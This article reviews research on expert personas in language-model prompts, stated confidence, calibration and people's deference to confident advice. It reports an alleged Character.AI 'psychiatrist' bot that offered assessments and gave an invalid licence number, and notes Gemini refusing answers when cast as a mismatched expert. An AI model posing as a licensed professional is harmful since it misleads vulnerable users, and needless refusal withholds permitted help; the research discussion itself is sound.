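# Expert personas, expressed confidence and user deference to language-model advice

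## Expert personas, confidence and deference: the basic concepts

An expert persona is an instruction that tells a language model to answer as a professional or specialist, such as "You are an emergency physician". A language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Many users write expert personas hoping for better answers, and some companies present their chatbots as doctors, lawyers or other experts. Researchers worry that the role makes a model sound more certain without making it more accurate, and that people follow advice because it sounds expert or confident, even when it is wrong. Computer scientists have mostly studied the first concern, by giving models test questions. Studying the second requires human participants and draws on psychological research on persuasion and advice that goes back to the early 1950s.

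A dice problem from Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, illustrates both concerns at once. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. With no role, the model correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes (1 + 1) totals less than 3, so the probability is 35/36. In the role of a mathematician, it wrongly stated, with no sign of doubt, that "there are 3 + 6 = 9 outcomes that result in a total less than 3". The first answer scored 9 out of 10 and the second 1.5.

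The role appears to have turned a right answer into a wrong one, but a single pair of answers can't establish that, so researchers run the comparison over hundreds of questions. The dice example also can't show whether anyone would believe in the nine outcomes, because no user took part. A role can affect a model's answers and its users differently. It might leave the answers unchanged and still sway a patient who sees the word "doctor" above them, or it might make an answer wrong that the user then ignores because she knows about dice.

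### How a role reaches the model

Developers usually set a persona in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally doesn't see. In *The Persona Paradox*, a study of medical models, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) set the persona there with one sentence, "You are a {persona}.", and kept the task instructions, cases and other settings fixed. They also ran every model with no persona and as a "helpful assistant". The "helpful assistant" control helps separate the effect of a medical role from the effect of adding any role.

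Users can type the same sentence into the chat, which makes it part of the user prompt. Hu and colleagues tested it in both the system prompt and the user prompt. They found that placement mattered for Llama, whose makers trained it heavily to follow system prompts, but made little difference for Qwen or Mixtral.

A product's name and description can also give a chatbot an expert persona. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) concerns Character.AI, a site where people create chatbot characters and talk to them. According to the petition, a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The replies brought up depression, offered to book an assessment and included an invalid Pennsylvania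 licence number. The character had had about 45,500 interactions with users by April 2026. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they illustrate how branding differs from a hidden system prompt, since users also read the branding. A hidden role can affect people only through the text it produces, while a visible one also works as a source label, meaning information about who or what produced the advice. Such a label can change how people take a text even if the wording stays the same.

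However the role is assigned, it adds no knowledge to the model. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and a prompt doesn't change them. Hu and colleagues write an ordinary answer as a draw from $P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question and $\theta$ the parameters, and an answer in role as a draw from $P_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)$, where $c$ is the persona. The $\theta$ is the same in both. Their personas ranged from about five tokens (words or pieces of words), as in "You are a mathematician.", to about 150. The long mathematician persona lists fields of expertise, includes a warning against sign errors and ends with "Accuracy is your highest value," but it contains no fact that would help with a question about two dice.

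An expert persona might still change a model's accuracy, because a model can make better or worse use of what it has learned. A few words of context might prompt more careful working, or might make the answer sound more like an expert's at the expense of its content. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona activates the model's instruction-following behaviour, which interferes with recalling facts, though they offer this only as a possible explanation. Only experiments can settle whether expert roles help or hurt on balance.

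### Three measures of confidence

Studies of "confidence" in language models measure at least three different things, often under the one word.

Stated confidence is a number the model gives for how likely its answer is to be right, such as "Confidence: 90%". The model usually gives this number because the prompt asks for it.

A hedge is a word or phrase that signals uncertainty, such as "might" or "I'm not sure, but". In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied expressions that publicly available chatbots produce, grouping them as certain ("Undoubtedly it's..."), moderately certain ("I believe it's...") or uncertain ("It could be..."). Uncertain expressions sharply reduce how often people go along with an answer. The researchers left out bare statements such as "The answer is..." because people rarely override them, so an answer with no marker already works as a confident one.

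Token probability is the probability that the model assigns internally to an answer, and reading it requires access to the model's calculations. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, a study of how models respond to other people's answers, did this for yes-or-no questions. They took the probabilities of the words YES and NO at the point where the answer begins and rescaled them to add up to 1. Suppose a model puts 0.54 on YES, 0.06 on NO and the remainder on other words. Then

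$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.06} = 0.9$$

and the log-odds, $\log p(\text{YES}) - \log p(\text{NO})$, come to about 2.2. Bajaj and Tiganj could do this for only one of their four models, because the interfaces to the other three did not supply the numbers. That is presumably one reason why work on commercial chatbots so often settles for asking the model how sure it is.

A model's token probability, stated confidence and wording can disagree for a single answer. A model might assign option B a token probability of 0.6, give "95%" when prompted for a number, and write "It is clearly B." The user sees at most the stated number and the wording. The label the model writes may not even be the one with the highest internal likelihood, so Abdullahi and colleagues count how often the two match.

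We therefore can't infer a result on one measure from a result on another. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that stated confidence rises when models take on expert roles, while accuracy stays about the same. This doesn't show whether token probabilities also change, or whether an ordinary reply in the role would contain fewer hedges. Abdullahi and colleagues instead compute confidence from the likelihoods of the answer labels, which patients would not see.

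### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model attaches 70% to each of a hundred answers and seventy of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

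Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the $m$-th group of answers (say, all those with confidence between 80% and 90%), and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that group. Within the group, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence.

If a model gives 100 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 60 are right, the answers form one group with a gap of |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, that second group has no gap. The two groups have equal weight, so the expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.30 to 0.15, even though the first 100 answers are as misleading as before.

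Because the formula takes the absolute value of the error, ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that states 60% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time also scores 0.30, but its users run a different risk, which is rejecting good advice. A low ECE also does not mean that the confidence is useful. A model that is right on 60% of questions and states 60% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

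ECE also can't distinguish a persona that raises a model's confidence from one that lowers its accuracy. Suppose a model with no role has an accuracy of 60% and an average confidence of 70%, a gap of 10 points. An expert role could widen the gap to 30 points by raising confidence to 90% or by lowering accuracy to 40%, and the ECE would be the same in both cases. Only the first matches the usual claim that a role makes a model overconfident without making it any better, so a study has to report accuracy and confidence separately.

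### Trust, reliance and overreliance

For users, the basic distinction is between trust and reliance. Trust is a state of mind, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is adopting advice or acting on it. Zhou and colleagues measured reliance because it is observable. Their participants played a game for points and could win only by going along with the chatbot when it was right. They could always decline and look the answer up later. People can say they distrust chatbots and still do what one recommends, so findings about trust need to be kept separate from findings about reliance.

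Reliance by itself is neither good nor bad. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and the measure of it is the share of wrong answers that a user accepts. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, the share of right answers that she rejects. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 70 right:

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 65 | 5 | 70 |
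| Adviser wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

Reliance is 89%. Underreliance is about 7%, since the user rejects 5 of the 70 correct pieces of advice, and overreliance is 80%, since she accepts 24 of the 30 wrong ones. She decides correctly 71 times, by accepting 65 correct pieces and rejecting 6 wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything would be right 70 times, so her judgement adds almost nothing.

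The denominator needs watching. Those 24 accepted errors are 80% of the wrong answers but only 24% of all the questions, and either figure could turn up in a headline. The second is the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}) = 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.24$$

An expert role could raise the first factor by making the model less accurate, or the second by making its errors more convincing, and most experiments measure only one of the two. The table also suggests testing any proposed remedy by whether it helps users tell right advice from wrong. A warning that made this user reject half of all advice, right or wrong, would fail that test, because it would cut overreliance from 80% to about 50% but raise underreliance from 7% to about 50%.

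### Why people follow credentials and confidence

Deference, a narrower idea than reliance, means adopting an adviser's answer because of who the adviser seems to be or how sure it sounds, rather than because of the reasons given. To isolate it, an experimenter has to hold the reasons constant. Hovland and Weiss (1951) did this in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* by giving Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether an atomic submarine was feasible, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy, or to *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy. The study covered four topics, and 61 students supplied the main before-and-after data.

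When the source was credible, the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position exceeded the share in which a student moved away by 23.0 percentage points. With the other sources, the difference was 6.6 points. The students learned the content about equally well either way, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz questions right, so the source's name seems to have changed what they accepted rather than what they understood. The effect varied by topic. The net shift was 36 points for an article attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when *Pravda* was named instead, while on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Each of those figures is based on around thirty cases, too few to draw conclusions from a single topic. The advantage of credible sources was also temporary, because over the following four weeks the students tended to lose the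 link between content and source, and their scepticism about the untrusted material faded. Later psychologists call the general effect source credibility, and experiments that label the same medical advice "doctor" or "AI" follow directly from this work.

Confidence works as a cue in much the same way. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to a Wake Forest University news report (2001) on Stone's adviser experiments, two thirds of participants would rather hire that adviser. Price and Stone proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more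 confident adviser knows more and is right more often. However, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

Much of this research uses what psychologists call the judge-adviser design. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the judge moves:

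$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A judge who guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, hears 190 from the adviser and settles on 162 has moved 12 of the 40 pounds toward the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.3. That is about the typical figure for numerical estimates, where people mostly stick too closely to their own first guess. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, kept the sequence of answer, advice and second answer, but the advice was a conversation of up to five minutes with a language model.

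It is reasonable to use such cues when they carry information. If an adviser is right 90% of the time when she sounds certain and 55% of the time when she hedges, a listener with no other evidence should attend to her tone. If she is right 70% of the time either way, her tone is uninformative. Among human advisers, confidence and accuracy often go together, though the link can be weak and is sometimes missing (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013, *Cheap talk and credibility*). A medical licence is evidence of knowledge because its holder had to train for years and pass examinations to get it. But telling a language model "You are a doctor" takes one line of text and adds nothing to the model's medical knowledge.

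People can also correct for a bad cue if they find out that it is bad. In the first study by Sah and colleagues, 184 participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser's average confidence was either 95% or 30%, and the advice in the first five rounds was either right or wrong. Participants learned the true weight after each of those rounds, and they gave the confident but wrong adviser low credibility ratings. In a second study, feedback was either unavailable or cost something, and confident advisers influenced participants whether or not their advice was accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested participants were in paying to see the adviser's record.

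## Models playing experts and laypeople: stated confidence and accuracy

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, by Chenjun Xu, Bingbing Wen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is the most direct test so far of whether an expert role raises a model's confidence but not its accuracy. They adapted research by the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy, who compared people's estimates of their own quiz scores with their estimates of other people's. Instead of people, Xu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-70B, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all from the first half of 2024.

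The quizzes were multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a 57-subject exam benchmark. One college question asks what fraction of a rolling disk's kinetic energy is rotational. The hardest questions came from GPQA, a benchmark written by people who have PhDs or are working towards them.

### Design and scoring

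Each model received the questions in sets of ten, each set twice. One request gave it a role ("You are a {role}") and told it to reply only with the letters of its answers, which the researchers marked to get its accuracy in that role. The other request asked only for an estimate, from 0 to 10, of how many of the same ten questions someone in the role could get right. An estimate of 7 counts as 70% confidence. The roles were an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. For comparison, each model also answered the questions with no role and estimated its own score.

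In psychology, overplacement means an inflated view of how one compares with others. Xu and colleagues turn it into a score for each role:

$$\text{overplacement} = (C_{\text{role}} - A_{\text{role}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

Here $C$ is confidence and $A$ is accuracy. The first bracket is the model's overconfidence about the role and the second is its overconfidence about itself. A positive score means the model overrates the person in the role by more than it overrates itself. The name is a little confusing because overplacement usually means ranking oneself, rather than the other person, too high.

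For example, GPT-4o with no role estimated that it would get 57.8% of the GPQA physics questions right, and it got 41.1%, so its own gap was 16.7 points. Suppose (these role figures are invented) that it estimated 85% for an expert and 25% for a layman, and that its accuracy stayed at 41.1% in both roles. Then

$$\text{expert: } (85 - 41.1) - 16.7 = 27.2 \qquad \text{layman: } (25 - 41.1) - 16.7 = -32.8$$

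When accuracy doesn't change, the accuracy terms cancel and the score is the difference in confidence, 85 − 57.8 = 27.2. As with expected calibration error, a fall in accuracy can produce the same result. The expert score would also be 27.2 if confidence stayed at 57.8% and accuracy fell to 13.9%.

### Results by role

All three models overrated the expert and underrated the layman, relative to their estimates for themselves. They differed on the randomly chosen person.

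| Role | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Randomly chosen person | Negative | Near zero | Negative |
| Layman | Negative | Negative | Negative |

The paper charts these effects but has no table of confidence and accuracy for each role. It describes accuracy only as "relatively consistent" across roles, which could include small changes. With no role, GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA biology ranged from 58.6% to 68.6%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. A change of three or four points from an expert role would be hard to notice on such a small set of questions. In a later test of other models, Hu and colleagues found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, so we shouldn't assume that they always leave accuracy unchanged.

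Still, people worry about models stating much higher confidence when they play experts while their accuracy stays roughly the same. Xu and colleagues conclude that giving models expert personas easily inflates their confidence.

### Whose score the model was estimating

The prompts in the paper's appendix make that conclusion doubtful. The model answers questions under the prompt "You are a {role}". For the confidence measure, it reads "A is an {role} in {subject}" and has to consider A's ability and estimate how many questions A can answer correctly. It is therefore predicting a third person's score, knowing only that the person is an expert, rather than rating its own confidence while playing the expert.

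It is therefore reasonable for the model to forecast a higher score for the expert, since experts know more than laypeople and the prompt gives no other information. Whether the forecasts were too high depends on how real experts would score, but no physicists or laypeople took the quizzes. The formula instead compares each forecast with the model's own accuracy when told to play the role. Suppose physicists would get 80% of a set right and the model forecasts 80%. If the model gets 41% right when playing a physicist, the formula counts this correct forecast as 39 points of overconfidence. Similarly, a layperson who guesses on four-option questions will get about 25% right. If the model forecasts 25% but still gets 41% right when playing a layperson, the formula counts it as underconfident.

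The gap between stated confidence and accuracy for the layman persona therefore depends as much on the answers as on the confidence. A model that played a layman faithfully would miss most of the hard physics questions, but these models apparently answered as well as they could in every role.

The difference in wording also complicates the comparison with the no-role condition, where the prompt was about how many questions "you can answer correctly". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how much stated confidence depends on phrasing by rewording the request for confidence in seven ways, for example by replacing "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability". Stated confidence scored 0.913 on a measure of stability, compared with 0.986 when the request for the answer was reworded instead. The drop is not huge, and wording probably can't explain why expert and layman estimates moved in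 opposite directions, since those two prompts share the same wording. It might explain some of the gap between the estimates for either role and the model's estimate for itself.

Replacing "A" with "you" would bring the experiment closer to how people use personas, but it would not show whether the persona changes the model's assessment or only the number it reports. A model told "You are a layman" might report a low number because a layman would. A better experiment would keep the answer fixed. If a model has chosen option C, the chance that C is correct doesn't depend on whether the prompt calls the model a physicist or a layman. Researchers could ask the model for that chance in each role, then ask again after telling it to drop the role. If the number rose in the expert role and fell back afterwards, this would suggest that the model was role-playing. If it stayed high, the role would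 seem to have changed the model's assessment of the answer.

Users might be misled in either case. Someone who reads "Confidence: 90%" below a chatbot doctor's advice will take it as the chance that the advice is right, even if the number only describes how sure a doctor would sound. If the number is only part of the role-play, a developer might fix the problem by asking for the model's confidence outside the role, but that would not help if the role had distorted the assessment itself.

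### Demographic roles

Xu and colleagues' second experiment does put the model in the role for both requests. The prompts begin "You are a {race} {gender} in the {age} age group" and then ask the model either to answer the questions or to say how many "you" can answer.

Accuracy again changed little, but stated confidence did change. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores in every demographic role. They did so most in female roles, and more in roles aged 18–24 or over 55 than in those in between. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly the same for every group. The paper contradicts itself on race. Its introduction says that models were more confident in an Asian role than in others, but its results describe Llama-3-70B as especially underconfident in that role.

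This is better evidence than the expert experiment that a role can shift a model's stated confidence while its answers stay about the same, at least for two of the three models. It isn't evidence about expert roles, though, and the models may again have been role-playing, here by reproducing a stereotype about how sure young women or older people are of their physics. Identity cues in the question can also matter. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) found that cues about sexual orientation and religion in medical questions shifted the models' answers and made their confidence a less reliable guide to accuracy.

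Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside three open models for patterns of activity that track stated confidence and calibration. They found a direction for each, and the two were at right angles, meaning that a push along one does not move the model along the other. A role prompt might push only along the first, which would change stated confidence without changing calibration. Miao and Ungar did not test roles, so this mechanism is a guess.

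### Answer-Free Confidence Estimation

Asking for confidence and answers in separate requests is a method that Xu and colleagues propose in its own right, as Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE). It has three steps:

1. Show the model ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly, with no answers or explanations.
2. In a separate request, show the same ten questions and ask only for the option letters.
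3. Mark the letters, and compare the share that is right with the estimate from the first step.

The usual method asks for an answer and a confidence figure together. Xu and colleagues also tried a quiz-like version, in which the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. They report that AFCE cut GPT-4o's average expected calibration error (ECE) by 58.4% compared with the usual method. However, their table appears to swap the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Averaging the nine subject columns again gives these figures, in percentage points:

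| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then an estimate | AFCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The reduction in ECE is 43% for GPT-4o and 46% for Llama-3-70B, while the 58.4% figure is for Claude 3 Sonnet. The middle column is arguably the fairer comparison, because the model also estimates a score out of ten there, and the main difference is whether it has just answered the questions. Compared with that column, GPT-4o's ECE falls by about a quarter.

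The improvement comes from lower confidence, since accuracy barely changes. On GPQA chemistry, GPT-4o estimated 69.4% after answering and was right on 38.9%. With AFCE it estimated 51.1% and was right on 37.8%. On easy questions, lower confidence is a drawback. Llama-3-70B got 90% of the college biology questions right under both the usual method and AFCE, and its ECE there rose from 1.4 to 17.1 because its estimates were now too low. GPT-4o showed a milder version of the same problem on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The usual method gave 87% confidence with 31% accuracy, and AFCE gave 25% confidence with 36% accuracy. (The paper lists an ECE of 6 points for the AFCE result, which can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, here 11 points.)

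A lower number is also not necessarily more informative. The appendix reports AFCE results for four more models, including Llama-3.2-90B, whose average estimate was exactly 80.0% in seven of the nine subjects, while its accuracy in those seven ranged from 33.3% to 95.0%. The model seems to have written "8" almost regardless of the questions. Its ECE for high-school chemistry was low, at 5 points, only because it happened to get 75% right. Even when estimates follow difficulty, as GPT-4o's did to some extent, a user can't tell from a score for ten questions which answers to doubt.

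Xu and colleagues suggest that answering first makes a model more confident because producing the answer dominates the process, so the model falls back on a standard high figure. Consistent with this, Miao and Ungar found that calibration got worse when models reasoned through a problem and rated their confidence in one go. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) suggests instead that models are more confident in an answer because they wrote it. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, and then asking how likely it was to be right, improved calibration by up to 26%. This explanation would also fit AFCE, where the model estimates its confidence without having written an answer.

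In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models rate their chance of success before and after answering. In nearly all settings, the rating after the answer was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics. AFCE would lead one to expect the opposite, but the tasks differ, so this isn't a failed replication. Kale's models worked through one problem at a time, so the later rating could draw on signs that the attempt was going badly. Writing down only ten letters provides much less evidence of this kind. I think separating confidence from answers helps most when answering involves little visible work.

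### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the expert-and-layman comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, but later studies show that the baseline without roles has changed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models without roles. Across all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. As with people, overconfidence was greatest on hard questions and turned into underconfidence on easy ones.

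Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which the correct level of confidence is known. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The real probability is calculated from US life tables. Six ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o, averaged 66.5% confidence when the real probability averaged 52.8%. Five models marketed as reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 53.5% confidence when the real probability averaged 54.2%.

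An expert role might therefore affect a reasoning model differently from the 2024 models, which were never well calibrated. A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy this closely might ignore the role, or the role might make its calibration worse. LifeEval would be a good way to test this, because telling the model it is an actuary doesn't change the correct answers about how long people live.

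The closest later studies test something slightly different. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for Accuracy and Confidence Elicitation in Medical LLMs* (Naderi, Atf and colleagues, 2025) tried four prompt styles, one of them "expert mimicry", on Persian medical board questions with five models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. Its abstract links overconfidence to two of the other styles, step-by-step reasoning and emotional appeals, but makes no such claim about expert mimicry. This is weak evidence against a large effect of expert roles, since the abstract would probably have mentioned a striking result. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) covers simulated personality traits instead of expertise. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares the same tasks with and without a persona, but it measures qualities such as depth of expert content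 and unsupported specifics, not stated confidence.

These confidence results all come from prompts that asked for a number, and the wording of ordinary replies may shift in the opposite direction. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert roles made answers longer, with more terminology, but also encouraged more cautious language. A model could therefore give an expert a confidence forecast of nine out of ten and still write "you may want to have this checked" when it plays one.

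## Expert roles on exam questions: whether accuracy rises

Xu and colleagues mainly studied confidence, but other researchers have tested directly whether an expert role makes a model's answers more accurate. Model developers have encouraged the idea. In their guidance, Google advises users to assign a role, and OpenAI suggests prompts such as "You are a world-class Python developer".

### Matched experts, mismatched experts and toddlers

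In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school's Generative AI Labs tested this advice on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a version of GPQA on which people with PhDs in the subject score about 65%. They also used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

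Each expert role began "You are a world-class expert in" and named one of eight fields, so the researchers could pair a physics question with a physicist, a mathematician or an economist. They also used three low-knowledge roles: a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old who "thinks the moon is made of cheese".

Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA alone. A model's answers vary between attempts. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that a model may get a hard question right only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts. With one attempt per question, a small effect of the role would be hard to distinguish from luck.

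On GPQA, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert role, and there were nine significant declines. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved under all five expert roles tested on MMLU-Pro, including a gain of 8.9 percentage points in the engineer role. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, but its GPQA accuracy rose by 9.8 points when it was told to answer as a young child. Each figure is based on thousands of answers, so random variation between attempts can't explain gains this large. But they probably come from some quirk in how a model reacts to a prompt rather than from the expertise in it, since a child's role can help as much as an engineer's.

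Low-knowledge roles more often reduced accuracy. The toddler role did so in four of the six models, and o4-mini did worse on GPQA in all three low-knowledge roles. Xu and colleagues' models had apparently answered as well as they could when playing a layman, but o4-mini seems to have answered partly as the role would, so a role can evidently lead a model to leave knowledge unused.

When playing an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts, usually saying it lacked the relevant expertise. Refusals can't count as correct answers, so they lower accuracy. They are less dangerous to users than wrong answers, because users can see that the model has refused.

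Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the null result. Every prompt, including the baseline, came with the system prompt "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly", so the baseline was not completely neutral. The reported confidence intervals for individual roles also extend about six points either way, so an expert role could add or subtract two or three points without this experiment detecting it. More attempts at the same questions would not narrow the intervals much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having only a few hundred questions.

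Basil and colleagues also found that roles can greatly change results on individual questions, and recommend trying several prompts for a specific use. Some of that variation must be chance, because if a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two batches of 25 attempts with the same prompt will typically differ by around 10 percentage points and occasionally by more than 25.

### Lower scores in small models

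Hu and colleagues found that expert roles lowered accuracy on the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions. Accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a minimal role and 66.3% with a long one. With this many questions, sampling error is under half a percentage point.

However, the researchers showed the models five solved examples, compared the token probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as the answer. Because the models did not write out any answers, this method can't detect any benefit from a role that prompts more careful working.

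The same roles did better on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks that another language model marks out of 10. Long expert roles raised scores in five of its eight categories, including writing, information extraction (+0.65) and science (+0.60), and lowered them in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). A "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79. The full version of this role tells the model to look for harmful requests, so it works more as an instruction than as a claim to expertise.

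Hu and colleagues suggest that roles interfere with recall, based on how models learn. In pretraining, a model picks up facts by predicting enormous amounts of text. Developers then use instruction tuning to train it to follow requests, adopt a tone and refuse harmful tasks. A role would strengthen these later behaviours. In support, they point out that the models with the most training on system prompts lost the most on MMLU and gained the most on safety, and that longer roles made both effects larger.

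This theory fits many of the results but does not establish the cause. Hu and colleagues list reasoning without examples among the abilities that roles damage, yet the score in MT-Bench's reasoning category rose by 0.40. They attribute that gain, and the gain in science, to better structure. The theory is hard to refute if a knowledge-heavy task can count as a formatting task when its score rises.

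Their MMLU results for five models raise a further doubt because the "any role" column averages all twelve roles in the study, including a storyteller and a "compliant assistant".

| Model | No role | Any role | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
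| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Roles in general lowered the scores, so expertise is probably not the cause. Llama's large drop also seems partly due to a failure of the test. The "matched" role for social science was actually a long description of a helpful assistant. With it, Llama got 21.8% of the social science questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Forgetting facts should not lower a model's score below the guessing rate, so the prompt may have pushed Llama towards one letter whatever the question. Removing Llama's default system prompt without adding any role also lowered its score by 4.4 points. To show that roles interfere with recall, researchers would need to compare them with neutral text of the same length and preferably examine what happens inside the model.

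Hu and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, doesn't depend on the explanation. The model answers practice questions with and without a role and judges which answers are better. PRISM then trains an add-on to imitate the role's answers that were judged better, and switches it on only for requests where the role seems likely to help. In Qwen, the add-on handled about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of the safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

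### Irrelevant names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, got more favourable results for expert roles. They tested nine open models, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Their measure for a task $T$ is

$$\text{expertise advantage} = M(\text{expert}, T) - M(\text{no role}, T)$$

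where $M$ is the model's accuracy. They count a result as a success if it is positive or not significantly different from zero, because a good model should do its best without being told to act as an expert. By that standard, expert roles succeeded on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. In most of these cases the role made no significant difference.

The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with a role tailored to each question, such as "expert in ancient history" instead of "history". It improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. But with even narrower roles, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Across all the models, each step towards a more specialised role added about 0.8 points. This is some evidence that the content of a role matters, though the benefit is small.

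The researchers also gave the models details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". In the worst case, accuracy dropped by almost 30 points. The most harmful name or colour significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. Picking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates how often this happens, since one of them will always look worst by chance, but chance can't produce a drop as large as the worst one on hundreds of questions. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped the two largest ones but tended to make the smaller ones worse.

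### Why the results differ in sign

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A loss of 3.6 points, like the one Hu and colleagues found with a minimal role, or a gain of 0.8 could easily go unnoticed in the Wharton experiment. The methods also differ. Hu and colleagues measured the probabilities of the four answer letters, while the others let models write an answer. The roles ranged from a few words to a long paragraph. Small models might also respond differently from large ones.

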